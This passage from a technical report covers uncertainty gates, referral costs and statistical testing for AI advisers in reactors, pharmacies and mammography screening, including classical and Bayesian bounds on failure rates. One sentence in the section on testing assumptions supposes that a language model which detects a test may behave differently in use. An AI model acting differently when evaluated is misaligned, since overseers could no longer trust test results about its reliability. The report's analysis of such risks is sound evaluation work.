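If a hospital instead has a fixed limit on the residual failure rate, it can read the pass rate from the curve. With a limit of 0.5%, it could pass 70% of these prescriptions. The limit should apply to the share of passed prescriptions that are wrong, not to wrong ones as a share of all prescriptions. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that the second measure gives less weight to errors at low pass rates. If a gate passed only ten of the 10,000 prescriptions and five of those were wrong, the residual failure rate would be 50%, but the errors would be 0.05% of all prescriptions.

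If the confidence score ranked the cases at random, the curve would be a flat line at 2.2%, and holding cases back would not make the passed ones safer. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses such a line as a baseline. Researchers often compare scores by the area under the curve, but this area includes pass rates that nobody would choose. A hospital that plans to pass 85% of prescriptions should compare the scores at 85%.

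The threshold also needs to be checked on new data, because the threshold that performs best in one test may do so partly by chance. The molecule study uses an algorithm that computes a threshold from a target residual failure rate and a confidence level. The researchers then measure the residual failure rate and the pass rate at that threshold on held-out data.

### NAMAC's data coverage assessment

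Wang and colleagues used uncertainty estimates from their ensembles and from Langevin sampling to build a gate for NAMAC's diagnosis network. They call it a data coverage assessment because it checks whether an input lies within the range the training data prepared the network for. If the epistemic standard deviation of the inferred fuel temperature exceeds a threshold, the gate classifies the input as uncovered.

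To score the gate, the researchers counted an input as covered if the network's error on it was below a limit. They did not check whether each reading fell within its training range, because readings that are individually normal can still be physically impossible together. A false pass is therefore a prediction with low uncertainty and a large error.

They trained the networks on 54 simulated accidents and evaluated the gate on 14 others, which gave 11,578 predictions. These are the results for the ensemble whose members predict their own variance:

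| Setting | Right passes | Right holds | False passes | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits from the training data | 2,990 | 7,151 | 978 | 459 |
| Error limit reset to 1.5°C | 3,968 | 5,805 | 0 | 1,805 |
| Best uncertainty threshold within the training range | 4,219 | 5,805 | 0 | 1,554 |
| Best uncertainty threshold in a wider range | 5,687 | 5,802 | 3 | 86 |

At first, each limit was the value that 99% of the training predictions stayed below. Resetting the error limit removed all 978 false passes but did not improve the gate, which passed the same 3,968 predictions as before. All of them now counted as accurate enough.

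The gate improved when the researchers raised the uncertainty threshold above anything seen in training. False holds fell from 1,805 to 86, but the change also introduced three false passes. The original threshold was too low because the ten networks' predictions differ slightly more on new accidents than on the data they were all trained on, even where their average is accurate. The higher threshold raised the pass rate from 34% to 49%, with a residual failure rate of about 0.05%. Since half of all the predictions had errors over the limit, a gate that ranked them at random would have had a residual failure rate of about 50%.

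However, as with the AUROCs, Wang and colleagues appear to have used the same 14 accidents to choose the thresholds and to score the result, so the 3 and the 86 are best-case figures. The three false passes could be neighbouring moments in a single accident. The researchers advise care with thresholds far above the training range, because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty and its values in training may be the best guide available. A test on new accidents, with the threshold fixed beforehand, would be much stronger.

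The ensemble's advantage depends on this risky step. Langevin sampling had 219 false passes and 856 false holds, even with a looser error limit of 2°C. But when the researchers kept the thresholds within the training range and counted each false pass as three false holds, the two methods had almost the same weighted error total, 1,554 for the ensemble and 1,506 for Langevin sampling.

### Why some of the scores fell to zero

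An earlier test used a simpler network with dropout on four accidents similar to the training data. Of 2,668 predictions, the gate correctly passed 2,584, wrongly passed 79 and wrongly held five. Two of its scores were therefore zero, the share of bad predictions that it held (0 of 79) and the share of its holds that were justified (0 of 5).

The second zero means little because it rests on five cases. The first shows a real weakness, since the gate missed every bad prediction, though all of those errors were under 5°C. When Wang and colleagues pooled this set with two harder ones, the gate held 98% of the bad predictions. All 6,251 that it held came from the two harder sets, so the pooled figure is no evidence that the gate works on accidents similar to the training data. Engineers need a test set with enough bad predictions of the kind they expect in use.

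### What a cost ratio of 3 to 1 implies

Wang and colleagues counted a false pass as three times as costly as a false hold because reactor safety matters more than convenience. With calibrated probabilities, this ratio would be surprisingly permissive. Passing a recommendation with probability p of being wrong has an expected cost of 3p. Holding it costs 1 − p, because a hold is a mistake only if the recommendation was right. Passing is cheaper when

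3p < 1 − p, which means p < 25%.

So the gate would pass a recommendation with a 24% chance of being wrong. For the gate to limit that chance to 2.5%, a false pass would have to be 39 times as bad as a false hold. For a limit of 0.5%, it would have to be 199 times as bad.

The ratio of harm between a false pass and a false hold makes little difference to the ensemble's result. Compared with the best threshold in the training range, the higher threshold avoids 1,468 false holds and adds three false passes, so it is better unless a false pass is more than about 489 times as bad as a false hold. The ratio matters more for Langevin sampling, whose final threshold does worse than holding every recommendation if a false pass is more than about 18 times as bad as a false hold. This problem does not show up when the threshold is evaluated at a ratio of 3 to 1.

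One defence of the ratio is that a false pass here is only a temperature error above 1.5°C or 2°C. The action that NAMAC recommended in 2020 had a margin of 20.9°C, so most such errors would not let the fuel overheat. But the researchers chose the error limit mainly because it made the uncertainty score look most discriminating, so neither the limit nor the ratio is tied to harm. It would be better to count a false pass only when the error is large enough to make the recommended action unsafe.

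### Later gates for reactor models

In 2024, Wang and colleagues connected the data coverage assessment to NAMAC's discrepancy checker. If the diagnosis network does not cover the reactor's state when the checker runs, NAMAC now issues a shutdown command. The checker runs repeatedly during an accident, and a single false hold in any of those runs is enough to shut down the reactor unnecessarily.

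The researchers also estimated their confidence that NAMAC's recommendations are correct, at 70% on the evidence from development and 79% during operation when every check succeeds. The 79% is roughly 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99. The two values of 0.99 come from tests of the data coverage assessment, while each 0.9 is the researchers' own judgement of how confident to be that one of the discrepancy checker's limits is right. They also rated the work on the digital twins' uncertainty as "Low". They note that the 79% may be an underestimate. Taken literally, it leaves a 21% chance that a recommendation is wrong, and a gate with a 3 to 1 ratio would still pass that recommendation.

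Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, tested a gate on far more accidents. Their neural network predicts 72 hours of a severe reactor accident, imitating a slower physics program called MAAP. The gate measures how far, on average over the run, the network's predicted reactor states lie from the training states. If the distance is too large, the fallback is a full MAAP run.

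The researchers set the threshold at the distance that 40% of 550 simulated accidents fell below, then tested it on 550 others. Without the gate, the network failed on 18 of the test accidents. The gate passed 202 accidents (36.7%), none of them failures, whereas a random choice of 202 would have included six or seven. With no failures in 202, the 95% upper bound on the residual failure rate is 1.47%. That bound is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the 40% level after comparing several levels on the same test accidents.

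The result also depends heavily on the definition of failure. A run failed if its predictions were worse overall than a flat line at each variable's average, which is a lenient standard. On average across four trained versions of the network, 8.8% of the passed runs did not meet a stricter criterion, for example because they missed the peak core-exit temperature by more than 100°C. If those runs count as failures and MAAP is always right, the cost rule would justify passing a typical accident only if a MAAP run cost more than about 9% as much as an error.

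The researchers also did not measure how much time the gate saves. Their network needed the start times of the safety systems, which came from MAAP's own records. Jeong and colleagues describe the distance as a diagnostic, not a safety gate.

### Whether displayed uncertainty helps people decide

The fallback is often a person who sees the recommendation and its uncertainty. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing people the uncertainty improves their decisions. In the first experiment, 445 people each made 40 judgments, such as whether a student would pass or whether a borrower was a good credit risk. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with its uncertainty.

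Showing people the prediction improved their accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty improved it a little more, but this extra gain was only just significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty also had a better sense of when they were right, and they took no longer to decide. In a second experiment with 600 people, showing a range instead of a single probability made no clear difference, nor did using a plot of dots instead of a needle.

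These results probably overstate what a working system could achieve. The researchers used the true answers to ensure high-quality uncertainty displays, and no deployed system has those answers. They expect poorly calibrated uncertainty to harm decisions.

Even with this help, only seven of 148 people (4.7%) were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of 150 (1.3%) who saw only the prediction. The rest would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. But people and the AI had the same information in this experiment. A referral is most valuable when the person has information that the AI lacks, such as an allergy that a patient has just mentioned to the doctor.

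### Over-reliance and the value of a review

The cost rule treats the fallback as someone who decides afresh. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may simply accept it. Suppose the reviewer never spoils a right recommendation but misses a share m of the wrong ones. A referral then costs r + mpC, and passing is cheaper when

p < (r/C) / (1 − m).

With r/C at 0.5%, the limit is 0.56% if the reviewer misses one error in ten, 1% if the reviewer misses half, and 5% if the reviewer misses nine in ten. A review is worth less when the reviewer relies more on the AI. A hospital that responded by passing more cases would be following the rule, but its reviewers would still rely on the AI as much as before. It might do better to have the pharmacist choose a drug before seeing the adviser's choice. Marusich and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which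 reports that measures forcing people to think for themselves can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Evidence from practice is harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme, PRAIM, in which software tags some breast X-rays as normal and makes no confident prediction on others. Radiologists spent less time on the images tagged as normal. A hospital would hope for this from a good uncertainty estimate if the tags are right, but it would also happen if radiologists trusted the tags too much, so reading times alone cannot show whether that trust was justified.

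The software also alerts radiologists when they are about to dismiss an image that it has classified as suspicious. Radiologists rejected some of these alerts, and the researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how often the radiologists were right.

### A gate for reading mammograms

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a full procedure for deciding when to act on an AI model's reading of a mammogram, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The model outputs a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. When the uncertainty is low, a woman with a low probability of cancer gets a normal result, and the clinic recalls a woman with a high probability for more tests. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms, as is standard for every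 woman in the Dutch system.

The data came from 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The researchers chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on data from the other half, which avoids the main weakness of the NAMAC evaluation.

| Measure | With the gate | Two radiologists for every examination |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 61.9% | 100% |
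| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The uncertainty estimate separated easy cases from hard ones. The AI's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 when its uncertainty was low and 0.87 when it was high. In the low-uncertainty cases, it detected 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The gate would have missed one cancer that the screening programme had found. The AI classed this image as normal with low uncertainty, but the two radiologists had disagreed about it.

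This is the best evidence here that a gate can reduce work without an obvious loss of accuracy, but it comes from old images. The difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations is only about two cancers in the test half, so the study cannot rule out a small loss. No radiologist worked with the gate, so the study provides no evidence about over-reliance or what happens when radiologists see only difficult images. Verboom called for further research, ideally a prospective trial.

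In clinical use, the gate would also have left 19% of the recalls to the AI alone, although according to Verboom most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggested that radiologists might also review the AI's recalls. This would add little work, because only about 24 in every 1,000 women are recalled.

Verboom told AJMC (2025), a medical journal, that the numbers would not apply directly in other countries. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each image. A referral there takes about half as much of radiologists' time, which lowers r, but a single reader may miss more, which raises h. These two changes move the limit in opposite directions, so an American clinic would have to work out its own threshold.

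### The load that referrals create

Other systems show similar savings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, lists reductions in reading work from about 38% in one British region to 63% in a Danish simulation. The review did not average them because the saving depends on where the operator sets the threshold and is "not a property of the technology". The number of women recalled fell by about 20% in a Danish programme but rose by about 13% in a Spanish one. A figure for work saved is therefore hard to interpret without the accompanying errors.

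Hospitals can also divide the work without an uncertainty score. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of sharing liver scans between AI and radiologists. The best one reduced the radiologists' work by 54.5%, and its detection of cancer was no worse by the study's standard. In this arrangement, radiologists checked the scans the AI had cleared, which guards against missed cancers even when the AI is confident.

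Less reading does not always free much of a radiologist's time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that reading screening mammograms took only about 9% of the working days of Norway's breast radiologists in 2024, or 6.5 full-time years of work. A 38% reduction in this reading would save about two and a half full-time posts nationwide.

Referrals can also arrive in bursts. A hospital with 10,000 prescriptions a year has about 27 a day, and a gate that refers 15% of them sends the pharmacist about four. Suppose a new laboratory system changes patients' records to a format the adviser was not built for, and the gate starts to refer 40%, or 11 a day. A pharmacist with time for only five will have to rush, and h will rise just when the adviser is least reliable. Raising the threshold to clear the queue would pass the recommendations that the gate was meant to stop.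 The hospital would do better to switch the adviser off for the affected patients and let doctors prescribe without it until engineers fix the records.

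## Bounding the failure rate by testing

Jeong and colleagues' gate passed 202 simulated accidents without a failure, which supports an upper bound of 1.47% on the failure rate. Demonstrating a target such as one failure in 500 pump accidents takes a much longer test. A short calculation gives the required length, but it assumes conditions that AI systems often don't meet.

### How many tests to run

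Let p be the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (pfd). A system with exactly this pfd has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent tests without a failure. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, n is roughly 3/p. If the testers are willing to accept one failure, they add the chance of exactly one:

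(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| pfd below 0.2% (the reactor target) | 1,497 | 2,371 |
| pfd below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| pfd below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

One failure therefore increases the number of tests needed by almost 60%. With one failure, 2,995 tests support a failure-rate bound of about 0.16% instead of 0.1%.

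The 95% means that a system no better than the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a particular system is better than the limit. The test also rejects many systems that meet the target. An adviser with a pfd of 0.1%, half the reactor target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,497 accidents without a failure. Allowing one failure in 2,371 accidents raises this to 31%. For a good chance of passing the shorter test, the adviser would need a pfd of about 0.01%, a twentieth of the target.

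When a system has a gate, only the recommendations that pass it count towards n. *READY or Not* (2026) follows this rule in a test of AI agents on clinical cases. The researchers chose the gate's threshold on one set of cases, froze it, and then calculated an exact 95% bound from the cases that passed the gate in a separate set of 375. Even if the agent made no mistakes on those cases, the bound on its failure rate would be 0.8% if all 375 passed and 1.5% if only 200 did.

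### Why testers should fix the stopping rule in advance

Suppose testers plan 2,995 tests, see one failure and decide to continue to 4,742. A system with a pfd of exactly 0.1% can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 tests or one in 4,742, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the testers had planned from the start to run 4,742 tests and accept one failure, the chance would have been 5%.

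Repairs complicate this further. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a real case involving the software of a nuclear reactor's protection system. The utility offered to show the regulator, with 99% confidence, that the pfd was no worse than 0.001. This takes 4,603 demands with no failures, or 6,636 with one. But the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so the engineers would have to fix the fault and test again after any failure.

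The regulator's first idea was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure as well as the successes before it, so it is less strict than it seems. A system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing each time, so without any repair it has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright proposed counting every demand since testing began. They start by treating all values of the pfd as equally likely and update this belief with the results, which makes each total one lower than in the classical calculation. The table shows the totals for two kinds of claim:

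| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 | Total demands for an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system needs another 5,635 demands without failure to support the pfd claim, which is more than the original test. If it comes on demand 4,602, the system needs only 2,033 more. Littlewood and Wright thought this too lenient for a system that had just failed, and preferred the claim about the next 1,000 demands. After a failure on demand 4,602, the system needs another 5,079 demands without failure to support that claim.

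The second claim is also closer to what a plant's managers want to know. Having 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, with no limit on how much higher.

Neither rule gives credit for the repair itself. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that the repaired fault may have contributed almost nothing to the pfd. They also concede that the rules are not cautious enough in one respect, because the calculation assumes that the pfd stays the same, while a bad repair could make the software much worse.

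The order of testing matters too. In the reactor case, the engineers ran the demands in batches of one type for convenience, such as all the pipe breaks together. A failure early in the first batch might reflect only the difficulty of that type, so they had to finish the whole set before applying the rule.

### Conditions that have to hold

The bound relies on four assumptions. The table shows how one false assumption could affect a claimed upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, based on 2,995 tests without failure.

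| Assumption | Example of how it breaks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tests follow the operational profile | Abrupt pump stops are 1% of the tests but 10% of accidents at the plant | An adviser that fails only on abrupt stops, and on 5% of those, has a pfd of 0.05% in the test and 0.5% in use |
| The tests are independent | They consist of 599 cases in five wordings each, and all five always succeed or fail together | The tests support a claim of only 0.5% |
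| The oracle is accurate | Reviewers miss half of all failures | The tests support a claim of only 0.2% |
| The version is frozen | The developer retrains the model | The tests do not directly support any claim about the new version |

Testers can depart from the operational profile if they know how much their tests differ from it and weight the results to match actual use, as with the two hospital wards. However, the simple formula for n then no longer applies.

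Assuming independence is reasonable for a protection system that acts once in several years and restarts in between. It is harder to defend for a language model. Earlier answers affect later ones in the same conversation, and separate conversations may rely on the same outdated document. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes independent tasks but calls this a simplification for mathematical convenience. Treating each whole conversation as one test removes only the first kind of dependence. A sample claim by Zhao requires 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes end in a severe failure. Supporting that claim would take 119 independent conversations with no severe failures.

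A hospital that rents a language model may not know when the version changes. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found large differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. The version also includes the filters and the rules that decide which model answers a question. A language model that detects a test may behave differently in use, and then even a test with the right mix of questions would give the wrong failure rate.

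### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, and for some systems it becomes impossibly large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows this for software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

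Such software fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets the target, testers would need to run it without a failure for about three times as long, or 340 years with 10,000 copies.

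The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what an assessor should expect from a system that has run for t hours without failure, if there is no other evidence about it. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). The argument then has three steps:

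1. Before the test, the assessor treats every value of λ as equally likely.
2. After t hours without failure, the assessor weights each value by e^(−λt), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. These weights add up to 1/t over all values of λ, so the assessor multiplies them by t to make them a probability distribution.
3. The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) under this distribution:

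∫ e^(−λs) · t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with the integral taken from zero to infinity.

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To conclude that a system has an even chance of lasting a billion hours, an assessor would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to start by treating all failure rates as equally likely. But they also show how strongly an assessor would have to believe in the system beforehand to reach a different conclusion. In one of their examples, to be 50% confident after a test of only 1,000 hours that the system will last a million hours, the assessor has to start with a 46% belief that it will. The test adds four percentage points, so almost all the confidence comes from prior evidence.

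The result is less discouraging for a system that people rarely use. If we count demands instead of hours, the chance of no failure in the next k demands after n successes is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). If the reactor adviser has handled 1,497 simulated accidents without failure, it has a 98.7% chance of handling the next 20 without failure. At one pump accident every two years, that is 40 years of use. But in a hospital that writes 10,000 prescriptions a year, the antibiotic adviser has only a 23% chance of getting through its first year without a wrong recommendation, even after 2,995 tests without failure.

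### Do advisory systems escape the limit?

Butler and Finelli identify an exception for systems with rare demands and fast tests. The expected test time before the first failure is

test time per demand × demands per mission / allowed failure probability.

They keep the target of one in a billion for ten hours and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Demands on the system | Expected test time |
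|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They doubt that many real systems benefit. Engineers cannot choose how often a flight control system receives inputs, and a system that receives inputs less often usually takes longer to process each one. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, which may take longer than producing it.

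The reactor adviser is a good candidate for this kind of testing because it is rarely called on and its target failure rate is modest. If each simulated accident takes a minute to run and check, 1,497 of them take about 25 hours. Demonstrating the strictest reactor target, 0.0002, would take 14,978 accidents and a little over ten days. The 14 accidents in NAMAC's second test would have supported only a claim that the failure rate was below 19%, even if every prediction had been right.

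The antibiotic adviser answers quickly, but checking its answers is slow. If two pharmacists each spend ten minutes on a case, 29,956 cases take nearly 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Testing a claimed failure rate of 1% would take only 100 hours. A monitor that checks a driver's attention ten times a second is much like the flight control system, and testing alone could not show that it meets an extreme reliability target.

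Faster computers have made long tests easier to run since 1993. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) concludes that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now matter more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reactor simulator hides a fault that makes the adviser fail in 1% of real accidents. This adds 0.0001 to the pfd that an assessor should expect, and running the same simulator a million times would not reduce it. An extra 0.0001 is acceptable for a target of 0.002 but not for one of 0.00001.

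Littlewood and Strigini hold that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford, and they reject the fixed limit of 0.0001 or 0.00001 that other writers have attributed to them. A developer could therefore demonstrate a lower rate by designing a system that is easy to test, for example by limiting the reactor adviser to a short list of actions that a simulator can check.

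### Predicting improvement from past failures

The bounds above treat the system as fixed. During development, engineers find and repair faults, so they may hope to predict the failure rate from how it has fallen so far. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the number of failures over time. A well-known one is the Goel–Okumoto model:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the number of failures expected by time t, a is the number that would eventually appear, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The failure rate at time t is the slope of m(t), ab·e^(−bt). The model assumes that the software starts with a limited number of faults, all equally easy to trigger, and that each failure leads to a repair that removes one fault and adds none.

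Suppose a is 100 faults and b is 0.01 per hour. After 100 hours, testers should have found 63 faults and should see a new failure about every 2.7 hours. After 300 hours, they should have found 95 faults and see a failure about every 20 hours. After 500 hours, they should have found 99 and see a failure about every 148 hours. Each further 200 hours of testing cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than seven.

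Real software improves more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini fitted a growth model to failures of a command and control system during testing:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, test time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain are harder to find and make less difference when repaired. Repairs can also add faults, and in some large systems a repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

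Growth models do not overcome the limit on extreme reliability either. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from six experimental programs to the reliability that flight software needs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A curve that fits past failures can also predict later ones poorly. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a curve to 14 days of failures in an IBM program. The curve steepened throughout those 14 days, so failures were becoming more frequent. When extended to 21 days, the same curve had a turning point halfway through day 15, after which failures would become rarer. This turning point came from the formula, because there were no observations after day 14 to support it. In one set of 200 simulated histories,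 a statistical procedure for counting such turning points gave a single definite answer only 22 times, and half of those answers were wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini are more positive about modest targets. No reliability growth model works best for every product, but engineers can learn which to trust for a particular one by comparing each model's earlier predictions with what happened next.

### Growth models and retrained AI systems

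Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so it may correct many errors at once and introduce others. This does not fit the idea that one repair removes one fault. Suppose the antibiotic adviser is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test cases, and retraining corrects 60 of them but causes 30 new errors. The total falls to 70, but the old version gave the right advice in 30 of those 70 cases. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (2025), a study of outages in machine-learning services, notes that growth models typically assume a finite number of defects. Reliability cannot fall in such a model.

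The kinds of failure reported for open language models can change between versions. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) found that crashes made up about 60% of 245 reported problems with the original Qwen model. The newer Qwen2.5 had 247 reports, and the share about incorrect behaviour rose from 21% to 40%. The researchers see this as a sign of maturity, because users who can run a model turn their attention to what it does. Reports about Llama fell by 68% between its second and third versions. These figures are based on counts of reports and don't measure how often the models fail.

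Researchers have nevertheless fitted growth models to AI systems. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on an image classifier. The experimenters altered images to mislead it, counted its mistakes, retrained it on the altered images and repeated this, for example 30 times. They then fitted growth models that took account of conditions such as the strength of the alterations, using 90% of the data to predict the rest. The classifier's accuracy fell at first and later recovered, so they needed a separate model in which performance can get worse as well as better. The failures also came from deliberate attacks, so the curves describe progress against those attacks, not the failure rate in ordinary use.

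Pan and colleagues also looked for trends in field data from self-driving cars, using California's records of test cars leaving autonomous mode. The number of these events per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and about 14% a month for Pony AI, and there was no trend for Zoox. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied twice as much as the simplest statistical model assumes. Once the researchers allowed for this, the fall could have been chance.

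According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, Min and colleagues had earlier analyzed the same records and found that both Waymo and Cruise were improving. That analysis followed individual cars, while Pan and colleagues used monthly totals for each company. The conclusion about whether Waymo's cars became more reliable thus depends partly on the choice of model. Exits from autonomous mode are also an imperfect measure of dangerous failures, because a cautious driver may take over unnecessarily and a car may do something hazardous without anyone taking over. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) adds that earlier growth models of self-driving cars ignored errors that spread from one part of the software to another.

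There is less evidence for AI agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's run as a series of random steps that ends in success or failure, and shows that the Goel–Okumoto formula follows when failures are rare. Many current agents are far from meeting that condition. Even the best agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested failed on a fifth of its tasks. Pan and colleagues report that no public collection of agent failures in real use records how much work the agents did, so researchers cannot yet check any growth model against those failures.

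Pan and colleagues recommend treating each retraining as a repair to a numbered version and comparing failures per unit of use before and after, which would help a developer decide whether further work is worthwhile. A hospital that needs to claim a pfd below 0.1% for the retrained adviser should still test that version on 2,995 new cases, unless it has other evidence. If the developer had trained on errors found in the old cases, the hospital could not reuse them, because the adviser might get those cases right without having improved on similar patients.

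## Combining test results with earlier evidence

The hospital's retrained adviser needs 2,995 new cases without a failure if the assessor knows nothing else about it. Usually the assessor knows more. Engineers may have reviewed the design, run the adviser on simulated patients and monitored the previous version for a year. An assessor who ignores this evidence treats a carefully built system the same as a carelessly built one. The earlier evidence is necessary for showing very low failure rates, because testing alone would take too long.

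Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and reweights it according to the test results, as Littlewood and Strigini did for failure rates. 95% confidence then means a 95% probability that the pfd is below the limit, which it does not mean in the classical test.

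### How a convenient prior can create confidence

Suppose that, after the design review, the hospital's assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001. Bayesian inference requires a complete distribution, so the assessor chooses a standard one, here a beta distribution that is highest at zero and falls steadily, and adjusts it until 90% of the probability lies below 0.0001. This distribution also implies, before any tests have been run, that the chance of a pfd above 0.001 is only about one in ten billion.

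The confidence comes from the shape of the curve. The review left a 10% doubt and gave no information about how bad the system might be if the doubt was justified, but the curve placed almost all of that doubt just above 0.0001. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that the conclusion is very sensitive to such extra assumptions when there are few or no failures. With plenty of failures, the choice of curve would hardly matter.

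### The worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. In the simplest version, the assessor states with confidence q that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most e, which is usually the developers' own goal. After the system passes n independent tests, the assessor calculates how confident they can be that the pfd is at most p, a less demanding limit than e.

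A system with pfd x has a chance of (1 − x)ⁿ of passing all the tests. The confidence is therefore A / (A + B). A is the sum of prior weight times (1 − x)ⁿ over all values of x up to p, and B is the same sum over all values above p. The confidence is lowest when A is as small as possible and B is as large as possible:

1. The weight q lies between zero and e. Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, A is smallest if all of this weight sits at e.
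2. The remaining weight, 1 − q, lies above e. Any of it between e and p would add to A, so the worst case puts it all above p.
3. Above p, (1 − x)ⁿ is largest just beyond p, so B is largest if all the remaining weight sits there.

This gives

worst-case confidence = q(1 − e)ⁿ / [q(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The two points represent the worst system that still meets the developers' goal and the best system that misses the limit. They are the hardest pair to tell apart by testing, so any other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least as much confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result that allows for failures during the tests.

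With e at 0.0001 and p at 0.001, these are the numbers of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence q | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good system and needs odds of 19 to 1. Each successful test multiplies the odds by (1 − e) / (1 − p), or about 1.0009, so 830 successes are enough. An assessor with 50% prior confidence starts with odds of 1 to 1 and needs more tests than the 2,995 required by the classical method, which uses no prior. The two methods require the same number of tests when prior confidence is about 56%.

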